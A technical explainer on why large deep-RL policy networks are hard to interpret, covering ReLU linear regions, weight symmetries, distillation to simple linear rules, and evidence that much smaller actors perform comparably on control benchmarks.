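# Why large reinforcement-learning policies are hard to interpret, and whether splitting them into simpler parts helps

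## What is a deep reinforcement-learning policy, and what would it mean to read one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does; in control tasks, engineers also call it the controller. The return is the total reward from one complete run, or episode, and training searches for a policy with a high average return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the same terms and distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to every action.

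When there are only a few states, a policy can be a table. Robots, vehicles and game characters have far too many states for that, so designers use a neural network instead, which is what "deep" refers to. The network often performs very well, but a person who inspects it finds a long list of numbers.

### A car that must back up first

A small standard task makes these terms concrete. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, part of a widely used software library of test problems, a car stands near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The state consists of two numbers, the position x (between −1.2 and 0.6) and the velocity v (between −0.07 and 0.07). The action is a force F between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). One step of the simulation computes

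new v = v + 0.0015 F − 0.0025 cos(3x)

new x = x + new v

The cosine term represents gravity, which takes 0.0025 off the velocity at every step where the hill is steepest. Full throttle adds only 0.0015, so a car that starts from rest at the bottom and keeps pushing right will stall partway up. It has to back up the left slope first to gain speed on the way down.

The agent receives 100 points for reaching x = 0.45 and loses 0.1 × F² points at every step, where F is the force it applies. An episode starts with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, and ends at the goal or after 999 steps. Doing nothing earns 0, while applying full force to the right for the whole episode earns −99.9, so an agent that has not yet found the goal has good reason to apply no force. A trained agent on the model-sharing site Hugging Face averages 93.46, which means it loses about as many points as it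 would in 65 steps at full force.

### Actor, critic and the network itself

The 100 points arrive only at the end of a long run of actions, and nothing in the reward marks which of those actions helped. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic, usually written Q(s, a), estimates the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the relation from which the critic learns:

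Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If chance is involved, the right-hand side is an average. The two sides differ at first, and training adjusts the critic to shrink the gap. It also adjusts the actor's parameters towards actions that the critic rates more highly. When the car is at rest in the valley, a good critic rates a push to the left above an equally penalized push to the right, because the left push leads to the 100 points. After training, the actor controls the car without the critic.

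Three algorithms of this family appear often in the literature. Fujimoto and colleagues' TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. It also updates the actor less often than the critics. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which rewards the policy for acting as randomly as the task allows, so that it keeps exploring. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which clips its training objective so that an update gains nothing by moving the policy far from the old one. PPO's second network estimates the return from a state without taking an action as input.

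The actor is usually a multilayer network. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The commonest such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. With two hidden layers, the whole computation is

h₁ = ReLU(W₁s + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

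output = W₃h₂ + b₃

where the W's are tables of weights and the b's lists of biases. Many actors then squeeze or clip the output into the permitted range. Everything in these lines is multiplication and addition except the zeroing, so as long as the same units stay above zero the network computes one fixed linear rule; the part of the state space where that holds is a linear region.

Haarnoja and colleagues gave their networks two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, and *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the same size. PPO's original robot controllers had two layers of 64 units and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, so results about ReLU networks do not carry over to them directly. A layer with p inputs and q outputs has (p + 1) × q parameters, or adjustable numbers. The car's network takes a position and a velocity as inputs and outputs a force,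 so with two hidden layers of 256 units it has 768 + 65,792 + 257 = 66,817 parameters.

### Two senses of "over-parameterised"

That looks like too many parameters, and such a model is usually called over-parameterised, but the term has a different, established meaning in statistics. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies it to a model with at least as many parameters as training points. With more parameters than points, infinitely many settings can fit the data perfectly, and the interesting question is why the one that training finds does well on new data. The textbook's example is a set of well-known image-recognition networks, which all had more parameters than the 1.2 million images in their training set.

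This count is hard to make in reinforcement learning because the agent's experience changes as its policy changes and there is no fixed training set, as Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025) point out in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The Hugging Face agent trained for 300,000 steps. If each step counts as one data point, an actor with 66,817 parameters would have several data points per parameter, so it would not be over-parameterised in the statistical sense.

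From here on, "over-parameterised" means that a policy network has many more adjustable numbers than are needed to express the behaviour it learned, since this is the comparison that matters to someone who wants to read the policy. On the mountain car, the gap is very large. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes a version of the task with 50 possible forces, in which a single linear policy performed comparably to the trained network it imitated. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) trained sets of linear rules to reproduce the actions of a TD3 network, a procedure called distillation. The network scored 93.7, and over twenty runs the copies averaged 90.8 with about six rules each. In a separate run with a coarser setting, three rules were enough. Each of those rules needs two weights,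 a constant and the two coordinates of a reference point that determines where the rule applies, so the whole controller has fifteen numbers.

The definition is somewhat loose, because how many numbers a behaviour "needs" depends on the form of rule one allows and how much return one will give up. The six-rule copies, for example, lost about three points. But on this task, the gap between fifteen numbers and tens of thousands is too large for these choices to change the conclusion.

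### What counts as reading

Fifteen numbers are easier to read than 66,817, but "easier to read" is vague. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without settling what they meant. Lipton wrote about models that make predictions and set reinforcement learning aside, but two of the paper's terms fit policies well and are still used.

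A model has simulatability if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. Of the three rules in Deproost and colleagues' small controller, this one governs the bottom of the valley:

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

When the car is at rest at x = −0.5, the force is 0.923 − 1.567, or about −0.64, a firm push to the left. If the car passes the same point moving right at 0.03, the velocity term adds 1.20 and the force becomes 0.55, a push to the right. Anyone can do this arithmetic with a pencil, but calculating the force with the network that has two layers of 256 units takes over 66,000 multiplications.

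A model is decomposable if a person can state what each of its parts (each input, parameter and calculation) means. The rule above is decomposable. Its positive weight on velocity adds force in the direction the car is already moving. Its constant outweighs the position term everywhere the rule applies, so a car at rest there is pushed left. The individual weights in a large network have no such meaning. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) observe in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* that a parameter in such a network is informative only in relation to the parameters of all the other layers.

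Even a linear rule has to be read carefully. Lipton warns that weights can change with the choice of inputs. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Weights also depend on the units of their inputs. Velocity's weight of 39.945 seems much more important than a weight of 1.846, but velocity never exceeds 0.07, so its term can change the force by at most 2.8 in either direction.

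A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. A decision tree with thousands of plainly worded questions has meaningful parts, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. For simulatability, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also requires that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole. Lipton concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Simulatability also comes in degrees, since following one path from the first question to an answer can be quick even when the full tree is unmanageable.

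Methods for measuring interpretability are less developed than these definitions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no set protocol exists for testing simulatability, and uses a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Many papers don't test people at all. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules from policies with continuous actions, follows the common practice of assessing interpretability by counting parameters. This is quick and repeatable, but it is only a proxy for how well a person can follow the policy.

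### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

There are two ways to make a policy that people can understand. The first is to build the policy itself from readable parts, such as a short formula or a small set of rules. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. The second is to keep using the opaque network and add an explanation after training, such as a picture of which inputs mattered, a one-sentence justification, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the network.

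An added explanation can be wrong about the thing it explains. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica, a news organisation, drew a faulty inference of this kind about COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica built an approximation of the score, found that race was important in the approximation, and concluded that it was important in COMPAS itself. Any surrogate runs the same risk, which depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its actions match the network's.

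The value of a surrogate also depends on how people use it. If engineers install the three-rule controller in the car and discard the network, the rules become the policy, and a mismatch with the old network matters only if it reduces return or safety. If the network keeps driving and the rules are only used to describe it in a report, the report is wrong about the car wherever the two differ.

### Who wants to read a policy

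A high return is evidence that a policy works, but it is only an average over the episodes someone ran. A score of 93.7 on the mountain car covers starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4, and doesn't show what happens if the car starts higher up or is pushed halfway. The people who deal with a controller have different needs. Deproost and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, list those who implement and test it, the factory worker who operates it, and the technician who adjusts its parameters. Regulations may also require transparency.

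An operator mostly wants to predict what the machine will do next, which is simulatability in practice. An investigator wants to find faults. Rudin and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system malfunctions and causes a crash, with no explanation available afterwards. They add that being able to read a model does not necessarily make people trust it, and may give them good reason not to.

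A safety engineer wants proof that holds for every state in some range, including states nobody tested. For the small controller, we can prove by hand that the first push is to the left from every permitted start. All the starting positions fall under the rule quoted above, which at rest gives forces that change steadily from −0.46 at x = −0.6 to −0.83 at x = −0.4. A technician wants to edit behaviour, for instance to soften the push without spoiling the run-up, which requires knowing what each number does. *ORCAID* partly supports this by using its extracted rules to improve the policies they came from.

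The mountain car is an easy case, with two inputs and three rules. For a simulated two-legged walker with 24 inputs, Deproost and colleagues' 2026 method produced about 117 linear rules on average. Each rule is still a weighted sum that a patient person could work out. But to follow the walker, that person would also have to know which rule applies at each moment, and what happens over a whole stride as the policy switches between rules. Does replacing a large network with simple parts, or dividing it into them, let us understand the whole?

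## Why is a large policy network hard to read?

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, and researchers often test control algorithms on it. Its state consists of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. The policy sets the torque at six joints. A common SAC actor for this robot has two hidden layers of 256 units and 12 outputs. It needs 12 because SAC trains a random policy, which has an average action and a spread for every joint. Counting each layer's weights and biases as before gives

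18 × 256 + 257 × 256 + 257 × 12 = 4,608 + 65,792 + 3,084 = 73,484 parameters

The mountain car's network, with layers of the same width, has 66,817 parameters. That is almost as many as the Walker2d actor has, although the car has only two state variables and the Walker2d actor has to keep a robot on its feet. The sizes are similar because most of the parameters lie between the two hidden layers, where their number depends only on the width the designer chose. In the Walker2d actor, these 65,792 parameters make up 90% of the total. None of them connects directly to a sensor reading or a joint, so a reader has no label to start from.

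The network is hard to read because its numbers only have an effect in combination, and the combination changes as the robot moves. Size alone wouldn't make it unreadable. A telephone directory can hold more numbers, and anyone can still look up one entry without reading the rest.

### A policy made of linear pieces

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the list of which units are on in a given state. As long as the pattern stays the same, we can leave out the units that are off and multiply the remaining weights together. For two hidden layers, let D₁ and D₂ stand for the operation of keeping the active units in each layer and zeroing the others. Then

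action = Ms + c

M = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃

For a SAC actor, this is the average action before it is squashed into the permitted range. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole policy as a collection of such rules, one for each linear region, with exactly one applying in any state.

A tiny controller shows how this works. It has two inputs, position x and velocity v, and two hidden units:

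h₁ = ReLU(x + v)

h₂ = ReLU(v − x)

action = h₁ − 2h₂

Each unit can be on or off, which makes four activation patterns.

| Units that are on | Where this happens | Rule for the action |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | v > x and v > −x | 3x − v |
| h₁ only | v < x and v > −x | x + v |
| h₂ only | v > x and v < −x | 2x − 2v |
| neither | v < x and v < −x | 0 |

Where both units are on, for example, the action is (x + v) − 2(v − x), or 3x − v. Each of the four rules is easy to read, but nobody could find them by looking at the weights one at a time. The 3 doesn't appear anywhere in the network, since it is the sum of two products, one through each unit. The effect of velocity also differs from row to row, even though the network has only six weights. Going faster lowers the action in two regions, raises it in another and makes no difference in the last.

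Neighbouring rules give the same action on their shared border (at x = v = 1, both 3x − v and x + v equal 2), so when the state crosses it, the action's slope changes but its value doesn't jump.

Policies with smooth units have no such pieces. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a flexible-beam controller with two layers of 64 tanh units, chosen partly because smoothness is desirable in physical control. The slope of such a network changes continuously with the state, so there is no finite list of exact rules to extract. The counts below therefore cover only ReLU policies.

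### How many regions there can be

With two inputs and one hidden layer, the border at which a unit switches on or off is a straight line across the plane of positions and velocities. Suppose we draw these lines one at a time, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. The first line makes two regions out of one. Each later line crosses all the earlier ones, so the tenth line adds ten regions and the 64th adds 64. A layer of 64 units therefore makes 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general formula for m units and n inputs:

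number of regions = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. No network of this shape can have more regions, and one with randomly drawn weights and biases has exactly this many.

When a policy network has few inputs, most conceivable activation patterns never occur. Sixty-four on/off units have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible settings, but with two inputs, at most 2,081 of them can occur. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) arranges all the settings of a policy network as a tree with a sub-policy at every node, which makes 2^(d+1) − 1 sub-policies for one hidden layer of d units. With two inputs and a wide layer, most branches of this tree correspond to no state. More inputs allow many more patterns, up to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for one layer of 256 units and Walker2d's 17 inputs.

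Adding layers can multiply the number of linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) explains that early layers can map many separate parts of the input space onto the same values. Any border that a later layer creates then appears in all of those parts, just as one cut through a folded sheet of paper leaves several cuts in the unfolded sheet. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) review the resulting upper bounds in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*. For a network with two inputs and two layers of 64 units, one bound is 2,081 × 2,081, or about 4.3 million regions.

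Real networks have far fewer regions than that. Hanin and Rolnick argue that the average number in a randomly initialised network is roughly Nⁿ/n!, where N is the total number of units, regardless of how many layers they form. For the same two layers of 64 units, that is 128²/2 = 8,192. To exceed it by much, units in the later layer would have to switch on and off many times as the state moves across the space, which means their weighted sums would have to cross zero repeatedly. This takes either very steep slopes or careful coordination between the slopes and the biases. A sensible random initialisation provides neither, and gradient-based training seems to have trouble producing them.

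Hanin and Rolnick tested this with tasks where extra regions should help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The formula predicts 4,608 regions for these networks, and training changed the count by no more than a small factor.

Newer experiments on networks of the same shape found larger changes in the number of regions, though the counts stayed far below the theoretical maximum of about 148 million. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted every region within a fixed square and found about 1,150 before training. After long training on 500 randomly labelled points, the networks had about 4,200 regions. After training on 10,000 points, they had about 40 and failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. These networks were classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to policies. But the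 results show that a harder task needn't produce more regions, and that a network with few regions may have learned very little.

A policy network can have too many linear regions to read, even though networks have fewer in practice than in theory. With 512 units and 17 inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's formula still allows about 3 × 10³¹ regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting them exactly is also computationally hard in general. But a walking robot passes through only a tiny part of its state space, so it makes more sense to count the regions it enters.

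### What training does to the regions

Control engineers often design piecewise-linear controllers. In gain scheduling, for instance, a controller switches between linear rules as operating conditions change. If reinforcement learning worked similarly, we might expect it to produce small linear regions around the states the robot often visits, where fine control is useful, and large ones elsewhere.

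To test this idea, Cohan and colleagues trained PPO policies on four simulated locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 ReLU units in one to four hidden layers, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then joined the successive states of an episode with straight segments and calculated exactly where this path crossed from one region into another.

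To isolate the changes in the network, they counted how many crossings the finished policy's path would have made at each earlier stage of training. On HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner whose results they treat as representative, the count rose by only about 50% over training. They also divided the crossings by the path's length and the number of units. The resulting density agreed to within about 30% across network shapes and was somewhat higher for deeper networks. So the number of units largely determines how finely a policy divides the states it visits.

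Paths from random actions had region densities in the same range as the trained policy's paths. Training therefore doesn't seem to concentrate regions where the robot acts, so the policy's skill must lie mostly in how the rules are tuned. Later in training, SAC policies followed much the same pattern. So did PPO policies on a lunar-landing task, which lacks the repetitive motion of running.

Cohan and colleagues trained new networks to imitate policies that PPO had learned on HalfCheetah. The imitators had the same shapes as the original networks and earned similar returns, but they crossed far fewer regions. This suggests that the behaviour itself doesn't require all those regions, so some of the complexity probably comes from the way reinforcement learning arrives at a policy. Possibly this is because a learning agent explores gradually, and its early experience fixes borders that later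 training only adjusts. However, the imitators also started from a different kind of random initialisation, which may explain part of the difference.

Few researchers have followed this up for policies. Qi and colleagues (2026) and *AffineLens* (2026) both review research on how regions evolve, and both still cite Cohan and colleagues' paper as the work on reinforcement learning. That paper covered mostly locomotion tasks, and its largest PPO policies had less than half as many units as the common Walker2d actor.

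### A new rule at almost every step

A larger network changes rules much more often. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) counted how many different linear rules a trained SAC policy used on Cheetah run, a task in which a similar robot has to run as fast as possible. The policy used about 950 in an episode of 1,000 steps, even though the robot repeats the same stride and would be expected to reuse rules. The paper describes the network as small, but the listed settings give it two layers of 1,024 units, or more than a million parameters. A network with layers of 256 units may therefore use fewer rules.

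A common way to explain a decision is to report the local coefficients, meaning the weights of the linear rule that applies at that moment. Suppose an engineer asks why the cheetah's rear knee pushed hard at step 400. The coefficients explain the push exactly, with one weight for each of the 17 inputs. But at step 401 a different rule with different weights probably applies, so the explanation covers only about one step.

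Listing all the rules doesn't help much either. Each rule has 17 weights and a constant for each of six joints, or 108 numbers, so describing a single run would take about 103,000 numbers, more than the whole Walker2d actor contains. The list also leaves out where each rule applies. We can work through a rule by hand, but describing where it applies is much harder, because it is certain to hold only while all 2,048 units keep their current on/off states. This puts 2,048 conditions on the inputs, though many will be redundant.

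Wabartha and Pineau also tried to simplify the policy by penalising large weights during training. With a mild penalty, the network reached a return of 815 but still used about 917 rules per run. With a penalty ten times stronger, it used a single rule and its return was 0.8. Networks with only four hidden units used between four and ten rules, but their returns were around 400. Wabartha and Pineau's own method, the HyperCombinator, limits the number of rules by design.

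### Do the rules really differ?

The 950 rules may amount to fewer than 950 different behaviours, because two rules are counted separately even if their weights differ only in the fifth decimal place. When the state crosses a border, usually just one unit switches on or off. In the tiny controller, switching off h₂ changes the rule from 3x − v to x + v, a big change because h₂ is half the network. In a network with 2,048 units, one unit's contribution may be very small, so the rules on either side of a border may be nearly identical.

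Research on other kinds of network suggests that this happens often. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most sampled inputs are likely to have their own linear map, but that the maps form patterns that can indicate redundancy. Plate and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gamba and colleagues, who found that many regions in trained networks have similar linear functions. Plate and colleagues then removed regions from models of chemical processes by merging units that switched on and off together and fixing the state of units that hardly ever switched. In a design problem that used three of these models, this cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

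The mountain car task provides some evidence from control, since about six linear rules could replace a trained TD3 network there and score only three points lower. Wabartha and Pineau accept that their policy hasn't memorised a separate response for every step, because its rules share most of their parameters, but they object that listing everything the policy can do still requires listing every rule. An exact description does require that, but if the 950 rules fall into eight groups of very similar rules, eight rules might be enough for a reader who is content with an approximate description.

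Neither Wabartha and Pineau nor Cohan and colleagues measured how much the rules differ from one region to the next, so we don't know whether such groups exist in these policies. We would learn more about readability from this fairly simple measurement than from another count of regions. The scoring guide in *ORCAID* has separate scores for whether regions are a sensible size, whether there are too many of them, and whether neighbouring regions predict similar actions near their borders. A policy could therefore score badly for having too many regions but well for the similarity of actions near their borders.

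### Why single weights and units don't help

If there are too many rules to read, one might try to read the network's own parts instead. Individual weights are a poor place to start, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. Take the tiny controller again, multiply the weights going into h₂ by 10 and divide the weight coming out of it by 10:

h₂ = ReLU(10v − 10x)

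action = h₁ − 0.2h₂

If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the policy's actions stay the same, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. We can also swap two units in a layer, along with their weights, without changing the actions. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d scaling factors, each of which can take any positive value, and d! possible orderings for a layer of d units. For 256 units, the number of orderings has 507 digits. Tanh units can also be reordered, but they can't be rescaled this way.

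So a weight of −2 doesn't show that the connection from h₂ is strong, because the weight could be −0.2 in a network that computes the same function. More generally, *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that a quantity that changes when the function stays the same describes the parameters, not the function. We also can't expect unit 17 in one training run to match unit 17 in another.

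Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a path from an input to the output (1 × −2 and 10 × −0.2 are both −2). It doesn't change the linear rules either, since they depend only on what the network computes. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes research that reconstructed the weights of certain networks from their behaviour, leaving only rescaling and reordering undetermined. Rules are therefore more reliable to read than weights, but their number is still a problem.

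Whole units are a more promising target, since a unit might respond to something a person could name, such as "the left foot is on the ground". The difficulty is that a network can spread a feature over many units. In the region of the tiny controller where both units are on,

h₁ − h₂ = 2x

h₁ + h₂ = 2v

Position is the difference between the two units and velocity is their sum, so someone who examined h₁ alone would find a mixture of position and velocity. A later layer takes weighted sums of all the units before it, so it can use a quantity spread over a hundred units as easily as one held in a single unit. Training adjusts the network to earn reward, and the usual objective does not favour arrangements that a person would find tidy.

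Spare capacity makes a policy network even harder to read. Suppose we replace h₁ with two identical copies and give each an outgoing weight of ½. The policy behaves exactly as before, but switching off one copy shows only half the effect. With a hundred copies, the effect of switching off one would be easy to miss. Trained networks don't usually contain exact copies, but an over-parameterised one has room for units that partly duplicate each other.

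### Why one step doesn't explain a run

Even if we had a short, exact rule for every state, we might not understand the policy's behaviour, because each action changes the state the policy responds to next. For example, in the three-rule controller for the mountain car, the rule for the bottom of the valley gives a force of −0.64, away from the goal, when the car is at rest at x = −0.5. Anyone who saw only that number would probably think it was a mistake.

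One step later, the car is moving left at about 0.0011, and the velocity term strengthens the push to −0.69. The rule's previous push affected this velocity, which is now part of its input. To see that the car is taking a run-up, we have to combine the rule with the equations of motion and follow the car up the left slope and back down.

With a different rule at almost every step, this becomes much harder. Assume for simplicity that the robot's physics are linear, so that the next state is As + Ba, where s is the state, a is the action, and A and B are tables of fixed numbers. If the policy's current rule is a = Ms + c, then

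next state = (A + BM)s + Bc

After 1,000 steps, the state depends on a product of 1,000 such tables, one per step, with about 950 different versions of M among them. Even a person who could read every M would have to run the calculation to see the result. Real robots are harder still, because their physics changes abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

This also limits how much we can rely on rules being nearly equal. Wabartha and Pineau trained networks with 32 hidden units to copy a SAC policy on Cheetah run, using a million states from the original's training. The copies reduced their average error, but none of them learned to run well. Wabartha and Pineau suspect that the small networks made their mistakes in a few critical states, and note that other ways of copying might work better. If they are right about the critical states, merging two similar rules could be harmless through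 most of a stride but make the robot fall at a critical moment.

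## How large does a policy network need to be?

Wabartha and Pineau's 32-unit copies may have run so badly because 32 hidden units are too few to express a running gait, or because training failed to find the right weights. The difference matters for interpretability because if good control takes tens of thousands of parameters, every short description of the policy will leave something out. A short description of an equally good policy may exist if the extra parameters only make training easier.

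Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, designed a toy problem that separates the capacity to express a policy from the capacity to learn it. The agent has to move a number s to a goal g. It observes the gap o = g − s and chooses an action a, which changes s to s + a. Its reward is minus the distance that remains:

reward = −|g − (s + a)| = −|o − a|

The best policy is a = o, which a single neuron with a weight of 1 can express. Yet none of the five algorithms tested, which included PPO, SAC and TD3, could train a one-neuron actor to follow it when the critic was also a single neuron. When the critic had two hidden layers of 16 units, the one-neuron actor learned the policy consistently.

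The reward formula probably explains this. The right policy is a straight line, but the value of an action peaks at a = o, and a linear critic can't represent a peak. It rates either larger actions or smaller actions as better everywhere, so in SAC or TD3 it pushes every action in the same direction. The policy in this problem needs only one weight, but learning it takes a few hundred, nearly all of them in the critic, which the agent no longer uses after training.

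### Linear policies on simulated robots

Evidence that policies can be small dates back to 2017, from experiments on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. These robots include HalfCheetah, Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant, the three-link Swimmer and the three-dimensional Humanoid. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies that set each joint's torque with a weighted sum of the sensor readings, which takes 108 numbers for Walker2d. They compared the results with published returns for neural networks trained by TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

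*Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) simplified the training too. Its algorithm has no critic. It starts with all weights at zero and draws random changes to them. It runs the policy once with each change added and once with it subtracted, then moves the weights towards the changes that gave higher returns. The last column below shows the best returns from this search, as listed in the preprint version, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018).

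| Task | Linear policy, policy gradient | Neural network, TRPO | Linear policy, best of random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

Each figure in the last column is the maximum over many settings and three random seeds, so the column shows what a linear policy can express but little about how easy such a policy is to find. When Mania and colleagues repeated the search with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. Random search was also weak on HalfCheetah, where it reached a return of 5,024 after ten million steps, compared with SAC's published result of about 11,500.

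Both groups took these results partly as a criticism of the tasks. The Humanoid receives 5 points for every step it has not fallen, so it can earn nearly 5,000 in an episode by standing still. The near-tie between 6,440 and 6,482 is therefore weak evidence that a linear policy walks as well as a neural one. The 11,600 from random search is stronger evidence, but *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that these benchmarks are more about exploiting approximations in the simulator than about learning to walk sensibly.

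Rajeswaran and colleagues objected mainly that every episode of the standard walker task begins with the robot upright and close to its normal stride, so a policy only has to work in a narrow range of states. A small push made their trained walkers fall, and they couldn't get up. In a harder version, some episodes began with the robot lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but with a less efficient gait than a neural network's. The best policy on this task passed the inputs through 500 fixed random sine functions and applied a linear rule to the results. With six joints, that rule has about 3,000 trained numbers, so extra capacity helped on the harder task, though training hidden layers gave no added benefit.

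A policy can also need fewer parameters when engineers design part of the controller by hand. In *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (2019), a linear policy with 77 parameters learned to walk at changing speeds by adjusting a separate component that already generated the basic leg movements. Without that component, neither a linear policy nor a neural network could fully match the target speed.

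### The same algorithm with three sizes of actor

The linear results compare different algorithms as well as different sizes. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison. It mainly studies a controller made of simple experts, but it also reports baselines from plain SAC networks of three sizes, each trained with the same settings on a million steps of experience. The table gives the average return over ten training runs, with parameter counts in brackets.

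| Task | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,214 (372) | 8,992 (1,842) | 11,810 (73,484) |
| Walker2d | 2,967 (372) | 4,021 (1,842) | 4,358 (73,484) |
| Ant | 4,163 (720) | 4,894 (3,800) | 5,255 (77,072) |
| Hopper | 3,076 (186) | 3,224 (672) | 2,636 (70,406) |
| Swimmer | 59 (108) | 72 (355) | 69 (69,124) |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | −4.82 (148) | −4.02 (484) | −3.75 (69,892) |

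For HalfCheetah and Walker2d, these counts correspond to small, medium and large networks with two hidden layers of 9, 30 and 256 units each, respectively. The medium Walker2d actor has 2.5% of the large one's parameters and gets 92% of its return, a shortfall smaller than the spread between the large network's runs. Results on Ant are similar. On Hopper, both smaller networks beat the large one. HalfCheetah is the only task where the large network's lead clearly exceeds the noise. The medium network gets about a quarter less return there, and the small one nearly two fifths less.

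Still, a network with two layers of nine units scored 7,214 on HalfCheetah, enough to make a cheetah-like robot run. Wabartha and Pineau's copies had more units and had to control a similar body. The two tasks aren't identical, but a lack of capacity now seems the less likely reason the copies failed.

The comparison is limited because the parameter counts match the actor alone, so we can't tell from them whether the critics shrank too. Vincze and colleagues kept SAC's usual neural critic for their own controller, and it would have been natural to do the same for the plain networks. If they used smaller critics, some of the performance loss on HalfCheetah comes from poorer guidance during training, and less of it from the actor's size.

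Mysore and colleagues controlled for this. On each task, they looked for the smallest equal-sized actor and critic that came within 10% of a target return. They then kept the critic at that size and shrank only the actor. Across their tasks and algorithms, they could remove a further 77% of the actor's parameters on average. For HalfCheetah with SAC, they ended with an actor of two 32-unit layers and a critic of two 64-unit layers. The return was 9,619, compared with 11,555 for the usual 256-unit layers, so the smaller networks again lost about a sixth of the return.

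Other results varied a lot with the algorithm. On Ant, TD3 worked with 32-unit layers in the actor but needed 256-unit layers in the critic, while PPO worked with 8-unit layers in both. On Acrobot, a simple task in which a two-link pendulum must swing up, PPO's actor needed only one unit in each hidden layer.

### Small actors collect worse data

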